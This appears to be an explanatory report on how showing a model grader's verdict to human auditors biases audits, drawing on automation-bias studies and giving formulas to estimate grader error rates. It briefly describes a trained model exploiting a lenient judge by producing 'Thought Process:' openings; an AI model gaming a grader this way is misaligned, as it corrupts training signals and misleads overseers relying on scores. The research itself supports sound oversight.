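# Showing or Hiding a Model Grader's Verdict from Human Auditors

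## Model graders, human audits and the three orders of review

A model grader is a language model that scores another system's output or marks it correct or incorrect. AI developers use graders mainly in training, where the grader's decision becomes a reward, and in evaluation, where many decisions add up to a benchmark score. Graders make mistakes, so people check samples of their decisions by hand. Whoever organises the check has to decide whether the auditor should see the grader's decision before judging the output, afterwards, or not at all.

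Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing systems that carry out tasks over many steps, distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders. A code-based grader compares strings or runs a program against tests. It is cheap and repeatable, but it can fail a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form. A model-based grader reads the output, often with a rubric or a reference answer, so it can grade essays and support conversations that string comparison can't. But its verdict, meaning its decision on one item (a pass or fail, a grade or a score), may differ between runs on the same output. The accuracy of its verdicts is also unknown until someone compares them with human judgment.

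### What a wrong verdict does

A grader can err by passing an incorrect output (a wrong accept) or failing a correct one (a wrong reject). What counts as correct depends on what the designer wants to reward. For example, a mathematics solution may reach the right number through an invalid step. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, note that passing such a solution is an error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

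Language models in this role lean towards accepting, according to the same survey. In one study it covers, a language-model checker working on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, produced 33.6% wrong accepts and 16.2% wrong rejects, while a rule-based checker produced no wrong accepts and 10.4% wrong rejects. But another model in the survey leaned the other way, accepting only 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

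In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat answers that earn reward, so a wrong accept rewards an incorrect solution. In a common arrangement, the model writes several responses to one problem, the grader gives each a 1 or a 0, and training favours the responses that scored above the group's average. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the grader passes one, training reinforces only that incorrect response.

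The harm from a grader's errors depends on whether the model can learn what triggers them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. One model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Errors with a pattern can be much worse. When researchers trained a model against a judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

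The reward figures may not reveal this. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a grader that passes every correct response and some incorrect ones, and they give the conditions under which average reward rises while correctness falls. They also prove that nobody can detect wrong accepts from the training record alone, however complete it is, because the same prompts, responses, verdicts and anything computed from them could occur if every accepted response were correct. Telling the two cases apart requires labels from outside the grader, which an audit supplies. However, Moya and colleagues treat each audit label as the truth, and an auditor who merely repeats the grader's verdict adds no new information to the training process.

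In a benchmark, a wrong accept inflates a score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because the benchmark includes intentionally impossible requests and counted doing nothing as the correct response to them. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, faulty string matching overestimated performance by 5.2%. Both errors came from coded checks, but a model grader that passes bad work distorts the score in the same way. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders for evidence of a language-model judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people.

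Wrong rejects lower a model's score. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grading penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks and a move to a less restrictive software set-up, so the grading fixes account for only part of the gain.

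### Three purposes of an audit

In a human audit of a grader, a person (the auditor) judges a sample of items that the grader has already judged, and the two sets of decisions are compared. An item that the grader passed but the auditor failed is an apparent wrong accept, and the reverse is an apparent wrong reject. Both are only apparent because auditors make mistakes too.

People run such audits to estimate the grader's error rate, to catch individual wrong verdicts, or to produce the best final label for each item. All three are often called "validation", but each requires different work from the auditor.

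An error-rate estimate covers all the items, including those nobody audited, so it needs a sample that represents them all. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known. It also argues that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another, so an estimate can no longer be relied on when the system under evaluation changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a checker's rate of correctly rejecting wrong responses fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the responses grew stronger.

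*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a grader with an auditor measures agreement with the auditor, which is not the same as correctness. One can correct for the auditor's errors if one knows how often they occur in each direction, and if they are independent of the grader's errors given the true answer. Showing the auditor the grader's verdict could break that independence. If the labels are sound, the sample is useful for more than rating the grader. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes combining human ratings of a subset with cheap model ratings of every item to estimate how people would have rated the whole set.

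An auditor may instead want to find individual wrong verdicts, either to repair those items or to find the flaw in a rubric. A random sample may be a slow way to do this, since most of a decent grader's verdicts are right, so it makes more sense to look where errors are likely. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' biases in international conflicts, gives an idea of how much the choice of items matters. It measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge model, Claude, agreed with two human annotators at 0.69 on a uniformly drawn half of the audited pairs, but at 0.24 on what the study calls the "disagreement half", where the annotators still agreed with each other at 0.67. The disagreement half is a good place to look for errors but a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate.

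The third purpose is to get the best final label, which matters when the labels themselves will be used, for example in an answer key or as training data. Discarding the grader's opinion would waste evidence about the item, but how best to combine it with the human's is an open question. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares giving people the AI's recommendation with collecting the two judgments separately and having a second person break the tie when they differ.

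The best order of review may therefore differ among the three. An auditor who copies the grader's correct verdict produces a correct label, but that label provides no evidence about the grader.

### One item under each order of review

Suppose a problem asks for every real number x for which √(x + 3) = x − 3. The solution squares both sides, rearranges to x² − 7x + 6 = 0, and reports two answers, x = 1 and x = 6. The algebra is correct, but squaring an equation can introduce answers that do not satisfy the original. Here, x = 1 makes the left side 2 and the right side −2, so only x = 6 is right. In a common kind of wrong accept, the grader passes the solution and comments that each line follows from the one before.

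In blind review, the auditor receives the problem, the solution and the marking instructions. She never sees the grader's verdict, its comment or any indirect clue to the verdict, such as a folder name that shows which items passed. If she tries x = 1 in the original equation, she marks the solution incorrect, and whoever later compares her label with the verdict finds that the grader wrongly accepted the solution. If she does not try it, she marks the solution correct and the audit misses the error, but the grader did not influence her mistake.

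Some researchers already validate their judges this way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations shape users' ratings of language models, three raters scored a random subsample without knowing the judge's scores or which model had produced each text. The annotators in *Poli-Bias* also worked without seeing any judge output. But Dietz (2026) stresses in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this method leaves the expert without support in a demanding task, and that people's standards can shift as they work through the items.

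Verdict-first review, also called unblinded review, reverses the order. The auditor sees "pass", perhaps with the grader's comment, and then confirms or overrides it. She may still try x = 1, or she may assume the solution has already been checked, follow the algebra, find nothing wrong and confirm. Displayed verdicts do sway people, and Dietz calls this uncritical confirmation the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". The file holds only one label per item, so a confirmation after a careful check looks identical to one after a glance. Seeing the grader's output can also help, however. If the grader had failed the item and commented that x = 1 does not satisfy the equation, the auditor could have verified this in seconds, which might have been useful on a solution forty lines long.

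In sequential review, the auditor records a judgment, sees the verdict, and can then revise her judgment. Suppose she marks the solution incorrect. The software stores that label and only then displays "pass". She can keep her label, or change it if she decides she was too strict. The software saves both labels, so anyone reading the file can see which she did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly classifies people's reliance on AI advice using the initial decision, the advice and the final decision. Someone who starts with a right answer and then gets wrong advice shows correct self-reliance by keeping the answer and over-reliance by giving it up. If the auditor's first label had been "correct", it would have matched the verdict, and readers could not have learned anything from her final label about her reliance on the grader.

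A similar choice arises in radiology, where software marks possible abnormalities on scans. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists the timing of the software's use among the factors that may affect clinical performance. In a concurrent read, the clinician can see the marks while interpreting the scan. In a second read, the marks appear only after the clinician has looked at the scan unaided.

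### Four terms for the influence of a verdict

Anchoring happens when a value people have already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* traces the idea to 1974 work by Tversky and Kahneman. For example, an auditor who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 on her own might give it 7 after seeing the grader's score of 8.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to stop looking further because of it, despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms, acting on a system's incorrect advice and overlooking problems it failed to flag.

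*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as following wrong advice in a given case. The auditor over-relies if she accepts the grader's "pass" on the flawed equation.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when an auditor who distrusts the grader overrides a correct verdict. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links over-reliance and under-reliance to what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse of automation in 1997.

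### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the three orders exactly. An auditor reviews 1,000 items, of which 700 are actually correct and 300 are incorrect. The grader accepts 630 of the correct items and 60 of the incorrect ones.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Incorrect items | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

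The grader has made 70 wrong rejects and 60 wrong accepts, for a total of 130 wrong verdicts. In a real audit, nobody would know these figures beforehand, since the purpose of the audit is to find them.

Without seeing the grader's verdict, the auditor is right on 90% of items, and her errors are independent of the grader's. She is therefore right on 90% of the items in each of the four inner cells of the table, including the cells where the grader was wrong. Real auditors' errors may not be independent. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that marked 49.0% of correct responses wrong in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If people also make more mistakes on hard problems, their errors will overlap with the grader's.

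The last number is the deference rate, d. Among cases where an auditor would have disagreed with the grader when blind, d is the share in which she reports the displayed verdict instead of her own. In the example, d is 50% when the auditor sees the verdict first, and she defers equally often whether she or the grader was right. The display changes nothing in cases where she would have agreed anyway.

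## How a displayed verdict changes what an auditor concludes

People who take advice from an automated system tend to make its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified patterns by their share of dark and light cells, and some got advice from an AI that misclassified one type of pattern. The advised group made more errors on that type than a group working alone, and almost none on the other types. The task was easy, so the advice probably caused the extra errors. An auditor who sees a grader's verdict is in a similar position and may repeat the grader's mistakes.

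### From the verdict to the judgment

According to the oldest account of anchoring, people start from the value they have seen and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Suppose an auditor would give an essay a 5 without seeing the grader's score, and considers anything from 4 to 7 defensible. If she sees that the grader gave it an 8, she comes down to 7 and has no obvious reason to go further. If the grader had given it a 2, she might have stopped at 4.

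An auditor can't partly adjust a pass or fail verdict, but seeing it can still affect how much evidence she wants before she disagrees with it. She has to find a definite error to overturn a "pass", and can confirm it if she finds none.

In the late 1990s the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different mechanism, the selective accessibility model. In their account, people who see an anchor first consider whether the true answer might equal it. To test this, they recall facts that would fit, and those facts then come to mind more easily when they form their own judgment. The anchor therefore changes the evidence they use as well as their starting point.

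In the equation example, an auditor who sees "pass" asks whether the solution could be correct. Every line of algebra she checks supports the verdict, so nothing prompts her to test x = 1. If she had seen "fail", she would have looked for a flaw, and might have tried substituting the answers into the equation early on.

The two accounts differ on what extra effort would achieve. If the auditor stops too soon, more time should bring her closer to the judgment she would have made without seeing the verdict. If she is gathering one-sided evidence, more time may only give her more of it, and asking her to look for reasons the verdict could be wrong would help more. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on AI advice when they had less time. That fits the first account better, although both processes could occur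 in the same person.

The auditor may also just be saving effort. Survey researchers knew this problem long before language models from dependent verification, in which one person sees another's classification of a survey answer while checking it. This is verdict-first review with a human in place of the grader. Beck and colleagues take four principles from that field: people try to reduce mental work, rely on shortcuts, let liking or trust replace checking, and expect a system to behave logically rather than randomly. The last could matter a good deal in a long audit, because an auditor who has confirmed twenty verdicts on similar problems may assume that the twenty-first follows the same sound rule.

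### Missing flags and wrong flags

Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, where a person overlooks something the system did not flag, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong flag.

In a grader audit, omission errors mainly leave wrong accepts uncorrected. The grader passes an incorrect solution, and the auditor takes this as a sign that there is nothing to find. Commission errors leave wrong rejects uncorrected, because the auditor believes that a correct solution must have something wrong with it. This correspondence is only approximate, because an auditor can follow a wrong pass as actively as a wrong fail. Software that marks spots on a scan leaves a healthy scan blank, but a grader issues an explicit "pass", often with a comment explaining why the reasoning is sound.

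An eye-tracking experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) measured both forms. According to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. Of the 60 cases in the final analysis, the tool had missed a cancer in 14 and wrongly marked something in another 14.

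When the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second (0.44 instead of 0.47). Catching a cancer that the tool missed means disagreeing with the tool, so the drop in sensitivity gives a rough deference rate of 32/71, or about 45%, which is close to the 50% in the worked example. But this calculation uses medians, and it hides any cancers that readers caught only in the second round.

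On healthy cases that the tool had marked, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong marks did not mislead them in the same way. One reason may be that each mark carried a score, and the tool displayed every mark that scored at least 10 out of 100. A low score may have reassured readers who were already worried about something. On one normal mammogram, the marks carried scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the patient when they read it unaided, but only two did with the tool.

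Alternatively, the readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall patients by the second round, which would have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity whatever the tool displayed. The study can't rule this out because the aided reading always came second. The eye-tracking data do suggest that the readers examined the missed cancers less closely, but the differences are small.

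Looking less at some areas is also part of how such tools help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. An auditor who concentrates on the lines mentioned in a grader's comment might likewise be more accurate on most items, but she would probably miss an error on a line the comment doesn't mention.

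### How far experience protects

The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories running from normal to highly suspicious, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Every suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, but the experimenters supplied a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

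In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real software and the mistakes it actually made. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. When the marks were available, the radiologists were instructed to examine them before the original images, so the study closely resembles verdict-first review.

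| Readers' experience | Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: wrongly marked spots rated "certainly not present", read without the marks | Kim and colleagues: the same spots, read with the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
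| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines what readers gained from correct suggestions, what they lost through wrong ones, and mistakes they would have made anyway. Any study that scores agreement with a wrong suggestion as bias has a similar problem, because it counts people who would have reached the same wrong answer alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors in training, uses this rule.

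Kim and colleagues avoided this by comparing each reader's judgments with and without the marks. The inexperienced readers were clearly affected. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 wrongly marked spots (three readers saw ten each), compared with 9 when they read without the marks. The very experienced readers gave the "certainly not present" rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without the marks. But this group also had only three readers, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

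In both experiments, the most experienced readers were the least inclined to follow a false alarm, so on this point the results conflict less than they first appear to. When the purported AI suggested too high a category, Dratsch and colleagues measured an average bias of 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among very experienced ones.

There is less reason to think that experience protects against omissions. Kim and colleagues did not test this, since they selected scans for the software's correct and false marks. Many of their readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment were specialists with a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues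 on what appears to be the same study. These specialists still caught far fewer of the cancers that the tool had missed.

Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. An auditor who expects to have to defend every override may similarly confirm a verdict she does not believe, and her label would then be weak evidence of her opinion. Accountability may also have the opposite effect. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel accountable for their own decisions show less automation bias.

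The marks also raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100% and cut average reading time across all nine readers from 179 to 136 seconds. The inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a change that was not statistically significant. That trade-off might be acceptable if the only goal is to find aneurysms. But an auditor could not use these readers' aided readings in the same way to measure how often the software is wrong, because the software had influenced the labels its marks would be compared against.

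### The AI label and the direction of the error

Seeing a verdict and believing that a machine produced it influence auditors separately. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the effect of that belief in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, already scored 5 out of 10, and asked what grade it deserved. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the right score was easy to work out. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the displayed score was too harsh, while the others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the displayed score was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether the score was attributed to a human colleague or an AI grader.

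They measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off. With a harsh score, the average distance was about 1.4 points when the label was "human" and 1.6 when it was "AI". With controls for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the human label. With a lenient score, the average distance was about 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model covering both cases confirmed that the effect of the AI label depended on the direction of the error.

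All four groups saw a score of 5, so the experiment isolates the effect of attributing the score to an AI and can't measure the effect of seeing a score. The null result for lenient scores is therefore not evidence that teachers ignored them. Under either label, teachers ended up further from the fair grade in the lenient case than in the harsh one. The displayed 5 may have pulled their grades up, or they may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a group that graded the same work without seeing a score. A different trial that the team registered in 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, includes a control group that receives no AI input.

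Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. The teachers rated the source of the score on several qualities, and the researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect in the harsh case. This is weak evidence because the teachers gave these ratings after seeing the score and choosing a grade. The explanation also requires the AI label to raise perceived ability, but the paper reports elsewhere that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both cases, with a smaller gap in the harsh one. It is not obvious how to reconcile the two findings.

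A harsh score in the teachers' study resembles a wrong reject by a model grader, and a lenient score resembles a wrong accept. The teachers' results would then suggest that auditors are less likely to correct a wrong reject when the verdict is labeled "AI-generated". The eye-tracking experiment points the other way, with large losses where the tool missed cancers and none where it made false marks. The results are compatible because the teachers' study compares two labels on the same score, while the eye-tracking experiment compares reading with and without a tool. Together, they still give good reason to doubt that one deference rate describes an auditor's response to both kinds of error. The worked example uses a single rate for simplicity, but a real auditor might defer to a "fail" much more often than to a "pass", or the reverse.

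The AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or rated their own technological literacy highly, but no clear effect among older teachers or those who rated their literacy lower. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain. Even so, someone choosing auditors should probably not treat confidence with AI tools as a substitute for subject knowledge.

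### Extra work, rewards and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues studied which features of a checking task make people accept wrong values. Their 2,784 participants, all crowdworkers in the United States, looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table, a statement gave the emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI", and the participant decided whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, modelling the errors on those that language models make. Each participant checked ten statements, and the results come from the last seven, four of which gave a wrong value.

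The researchers varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to reject it.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the first change had an effect. Participants who had to supply the right value rejected fewer of the AI's values. They let more wrong values through but also overturned fewer correct ones, so accuracy was similar with the requirement (68%) and without it (66%), with no difference in the regression analysis. Still, the result suggests that an audit form favours confirmation if the auditor must write a justification to override the grader but can confirm with one click. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the values and another correct the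 rejected ones, so that rejecting a value creates no extra work for the first group.

The null results are also informative, within limits. People were no more careful after three wrong values in a row, and no more trusting after three correct ones. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small and most participants could not expect to win it, or because they were already doing their best.

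The kind of error mattered far more than any of these manipulations. Participants caught 82% of values with a typing error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for counting emissions. On one table the value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules, and only 21% of participants recognised it as correct. No group worked without the AI's values, so we can't separate the effect of deference to the AI from the difficulty of the task. The extra answer x = 1 in the equation is an error of the harder kind, because an auditor has to know to check for it.

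Attitudes to AI also predicted performance. Among the 1,230 people who completed the task after answering a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong values but rejected more correct ones. This pattern held after controls for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but attitudes were not randomly assigned, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that, in a classification task, people who followed more of an AI's wrong advice also rated the advice as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43) and trusted medical AI more (0.35).

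Beck and colleagues infer from this that AI researchers may let more errors through when they check automated systems themselves, because they probably view AI more favourably than most people do. The experiment did not test any AI researchers, but they often audit model graders.

### Discounting correct advice

People also reject automated advice when it is right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, although giving them information about the patient's context did. The paper attributes the lack of benefit from the AI to two errors by the radiologists, who gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

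Suppose an auditor starts undecided about a solution, and after reading it puts the odds that it is correct at 4 to 1. The grader then passes it, and the grader is four times as likely to pass a correct solution as an incorrect one. If the grader's evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the grader noticed exactly the same features she did, its pass adds nothing and she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. An auditor who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident whenever the grader agrees with her. One who gives the verdict too little weight will adjust her view too little when the grader disagrees with her and is right.

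A randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning points to a similar loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for doctors, reports that physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better if they had adopted the model's answers. We can't tell from the trial how often they saw a good answer and rejected it, because some may have asked the model poor questions or hardly used it.

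The same people can over-rely or under-rely on a system's advice, depending partly on the circumstances. Research that Beck and colleagues review suggests that people favour the advice if the system has already performed well, particularly if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. They turn away from it after seeing it err, even when it still does better than people overall. However, the first three values made no difference in Beck and colleagues' own experiment, which is a reason not to put too much weight on this research. Three items may be too few to establish a reputation, or people may already hold firm opinions about AI. Time pressure, inexperience and extra work for disagreeing make people more likely to accept the verdict, while scepticism about AI makes them less likely to.

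Ignoring the verdict and reacting against it have different effects on an audit. If the auditor gives the verdict no weight, her labels are the same as in a blind review, so the estimate of the grader's error rate is unaffected, though she misses a chance to improve her labels. If she overrides correct verdicts because she distrusts the grader or wants to prove her independence, she creates apparent errors that the grader never made. The deference rate does not capture these overrides because it counts only moves towards the verdict.

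### From simulated aids to real graders

None of these experiments had people audit a real model grader. The teachers' task comes closest, but no AI had produced the score they saw, and each teacher judged only one item. The checklist also made the right answer unusually easy to find. Goulas and colleagues point out that in ordinary grading, ambiguity and fatigue could make people rely more on the AI or judge more independently.

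In experiments with simulated aids, the experimenter chooses which items get wrong advice. A real grader's errors are likely to be concentrated on hard items, where the auditor is also less sure of her own judgment and has fewer grounds for disputing the verdict. Experiments that place wrong advice on items people could easily judge alone may therefore underestimate deference. The aneurysm and eye-tracking studies are better guides here because the software's errors were real, but both studies are small.

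The error rates in the experiments are also far higher than most graders' would be. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, 28 of 60 cases in the eye-tracking study and 4 of the 7 tables that counted in Beck and colleagues' study, compared with 13% of items in the worked example. People who see an error every few minutes have more reason to become suspicious than an auditor who sees one an hour, so the laboratory figures could again be too low. On the other hand, some experimenters encouraged trust beforehand. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct marks, partly to build confidence in the software.

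Medical experiments also inflate the share of diseased cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases to study how radiologists respond to high prevalence and to AI support. In the large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, ordinary reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. Readers who expect cancer in half the images may search differently from those who expect almost none. Auditors probably also search differently depending on whether they think a batch is mostly correct or full of mistakes.

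Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or design-limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The same judgment seems right for grader audits. The experiments make it likely that auditors who see the verdict first will confirm some grader errors they would have caught alone, especially if they are inexperienced or the error is hard to spot, but they don't provide a deference rate that an organisation could apply to its own auditors.

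## Measuring the grader's error rate from auditors' labels

The auditor's own mistakes create some disagreements with the grader and hide some of the grader's errors, so the number of disagreements is not the number of grader errors. A short calculation can convert the number of disagreements into the grader's error rate, provided the auditor judged without seeing the grader's verdicts.

### What disagreement measures

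Let e be the grader's error rate and a the auditor's accuracy when blind. If every label is either "correct" or "incorrect", the two can disagree in only two ways. The grader is wrong and the auditor right on a share e·a of the items, and the grader is right and the auditor wrong on a share (1 − e)(1 − a). The disagreement rate D is the sum:

D = e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a)

Solving for e gives:

e = (D − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

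The numerator subtracts 1 − a, the rate at which the auditor would mistakenly disagree with a perfect grader. The denominator is 2a − 1 because a grader error raises the chance of disagreement by only that much, from 1 − a to a.

In the worked example, e is 13% and a is 90%. The table gives the expected number of disagreements in each group of items, including when the auditor sees the verdict first and defers half the time.

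| | Items | Disagreements, blind | Disagreements, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, grader accepts | 630 | 63 | 31.5 |
| Correct, grader rejects | 70 | 63 | 31.5 |
| Incorrect, grader accepts | 60 | 54 | 27 |
| Incorrect, grader rejects | 240 | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 204 | 102 |

The blind auditor disagrees with 204 verdicts, correctly in 117 cases and mistakenly in 87. Taking 20.4% as the grader's error rate would overstate it by more than half. The formula corrects for her mistakes and gives (0.204 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.13.

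The raw rate at which blind auditors disagree with a grader overstates the error rate of any grader that is right more than half the time, and the overstatement is larger for more accurate graders. If the grader were wrong on only 1% of items, an auditor who is wrong on 10% of items would still disagree with 10.8% of its verdicts.

The same correction works for each verdict separately. The auditor fails 117 of the 690 items that the grader accepted, or 17.0%. The formula corrects this to 8.7%, the true share of wrong accepts (60 out of 690).

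Epidemiologists know this calculation as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, treating the judge as the imperfect test. In an audit, the auditor is the imperfect test and a wrong verdict is the disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version, which allows two different accuracies. For an audit, let q₁ be the chance that the auditor disagrees with a wrong verdict, and q₀ the chance that she agrees with a right one. Then:

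e = (D + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Setting both equal to a gives back the simpler formula.

### What happens when the auditor sees the verdict first

Deference turns a share d of the disagreements into agreements, so D falls to (1 − d)·D. If d is 50%, the auditor in the example reports 102 disagreements instead of 204, and the formula gives (0.102 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.0025. The organisation would conclude that the grader makes two or three mistakes per 1,000 items, when it makes 130.

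The estimate falls by much more than half because the formula still subtracts the full 10% for the auditor's mistakes, although she now reports only half of the disagreements those mistakes would have caused. The uncorrected figure of 10.2% would be much closer to the true error rate, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

The audit also misses more individual errors. The blind auditor reports 54 of the 60 wrong accepts, and the verdict-first auditor reports 27.

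For accepted items alone, the formula gives an impossible error rate of −1.9%. The auditor now fails 58.5 of the 690, or 8.5%, which is less than the 10% she would fail by mistake even if every accept were correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction for a different purpose, sets negative estimates to zero. That is sensible when the shortfall is due to chance, but here it would lead the analyst to report no wrong accepts. A negative estimate in a large audit is therefore a reason to check whether the auditors could see the verdicts.

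The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem either. If the 1,000 items are a random sample from a larger set and the value of a is known exactly, blind review gives 13% plus or minus about 3.1 percentage points. Verdict-first review gives 0.3% plus or minus about 2.3 points, so the wrong estimate looks more precise.

If the analyst knew d, she could divide the 102 disagreements by 1 − d and recover the 204. But a small mistake about d would change her estimate of the error rate a lot. She would estimate 8.8% if she believed d was 40%, and 19.4% if she believed it was 60%. An experiment can estimate d for a particular group of auditors, but d probably differs between auditors, as suggested by the link with attitudes to AI in Beck and colleagues' emissions task.

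### When blind labels mislead

The simple formula assumes that the auditor is equally accurate on items the grader got right and items it got wrong. With two possible labels, this is the same as assuming that the auditor's and the grader's errors are independent. Hiding the verdict removes one reason for the errors to be related, but others remain.

Suppose the grader's errors fall mostly on hard problems, and the auditor is right on 70% of the items the grader got wrong and 93% of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 90%. She now disagrees with about 152 of the 1,000 verdicts, and the simple formula gives an error rate of 6.5%, half the true rate of 13%, even though she never saw a verdict. The general formula would give the correct rate, but it requires knowing both accuracies.

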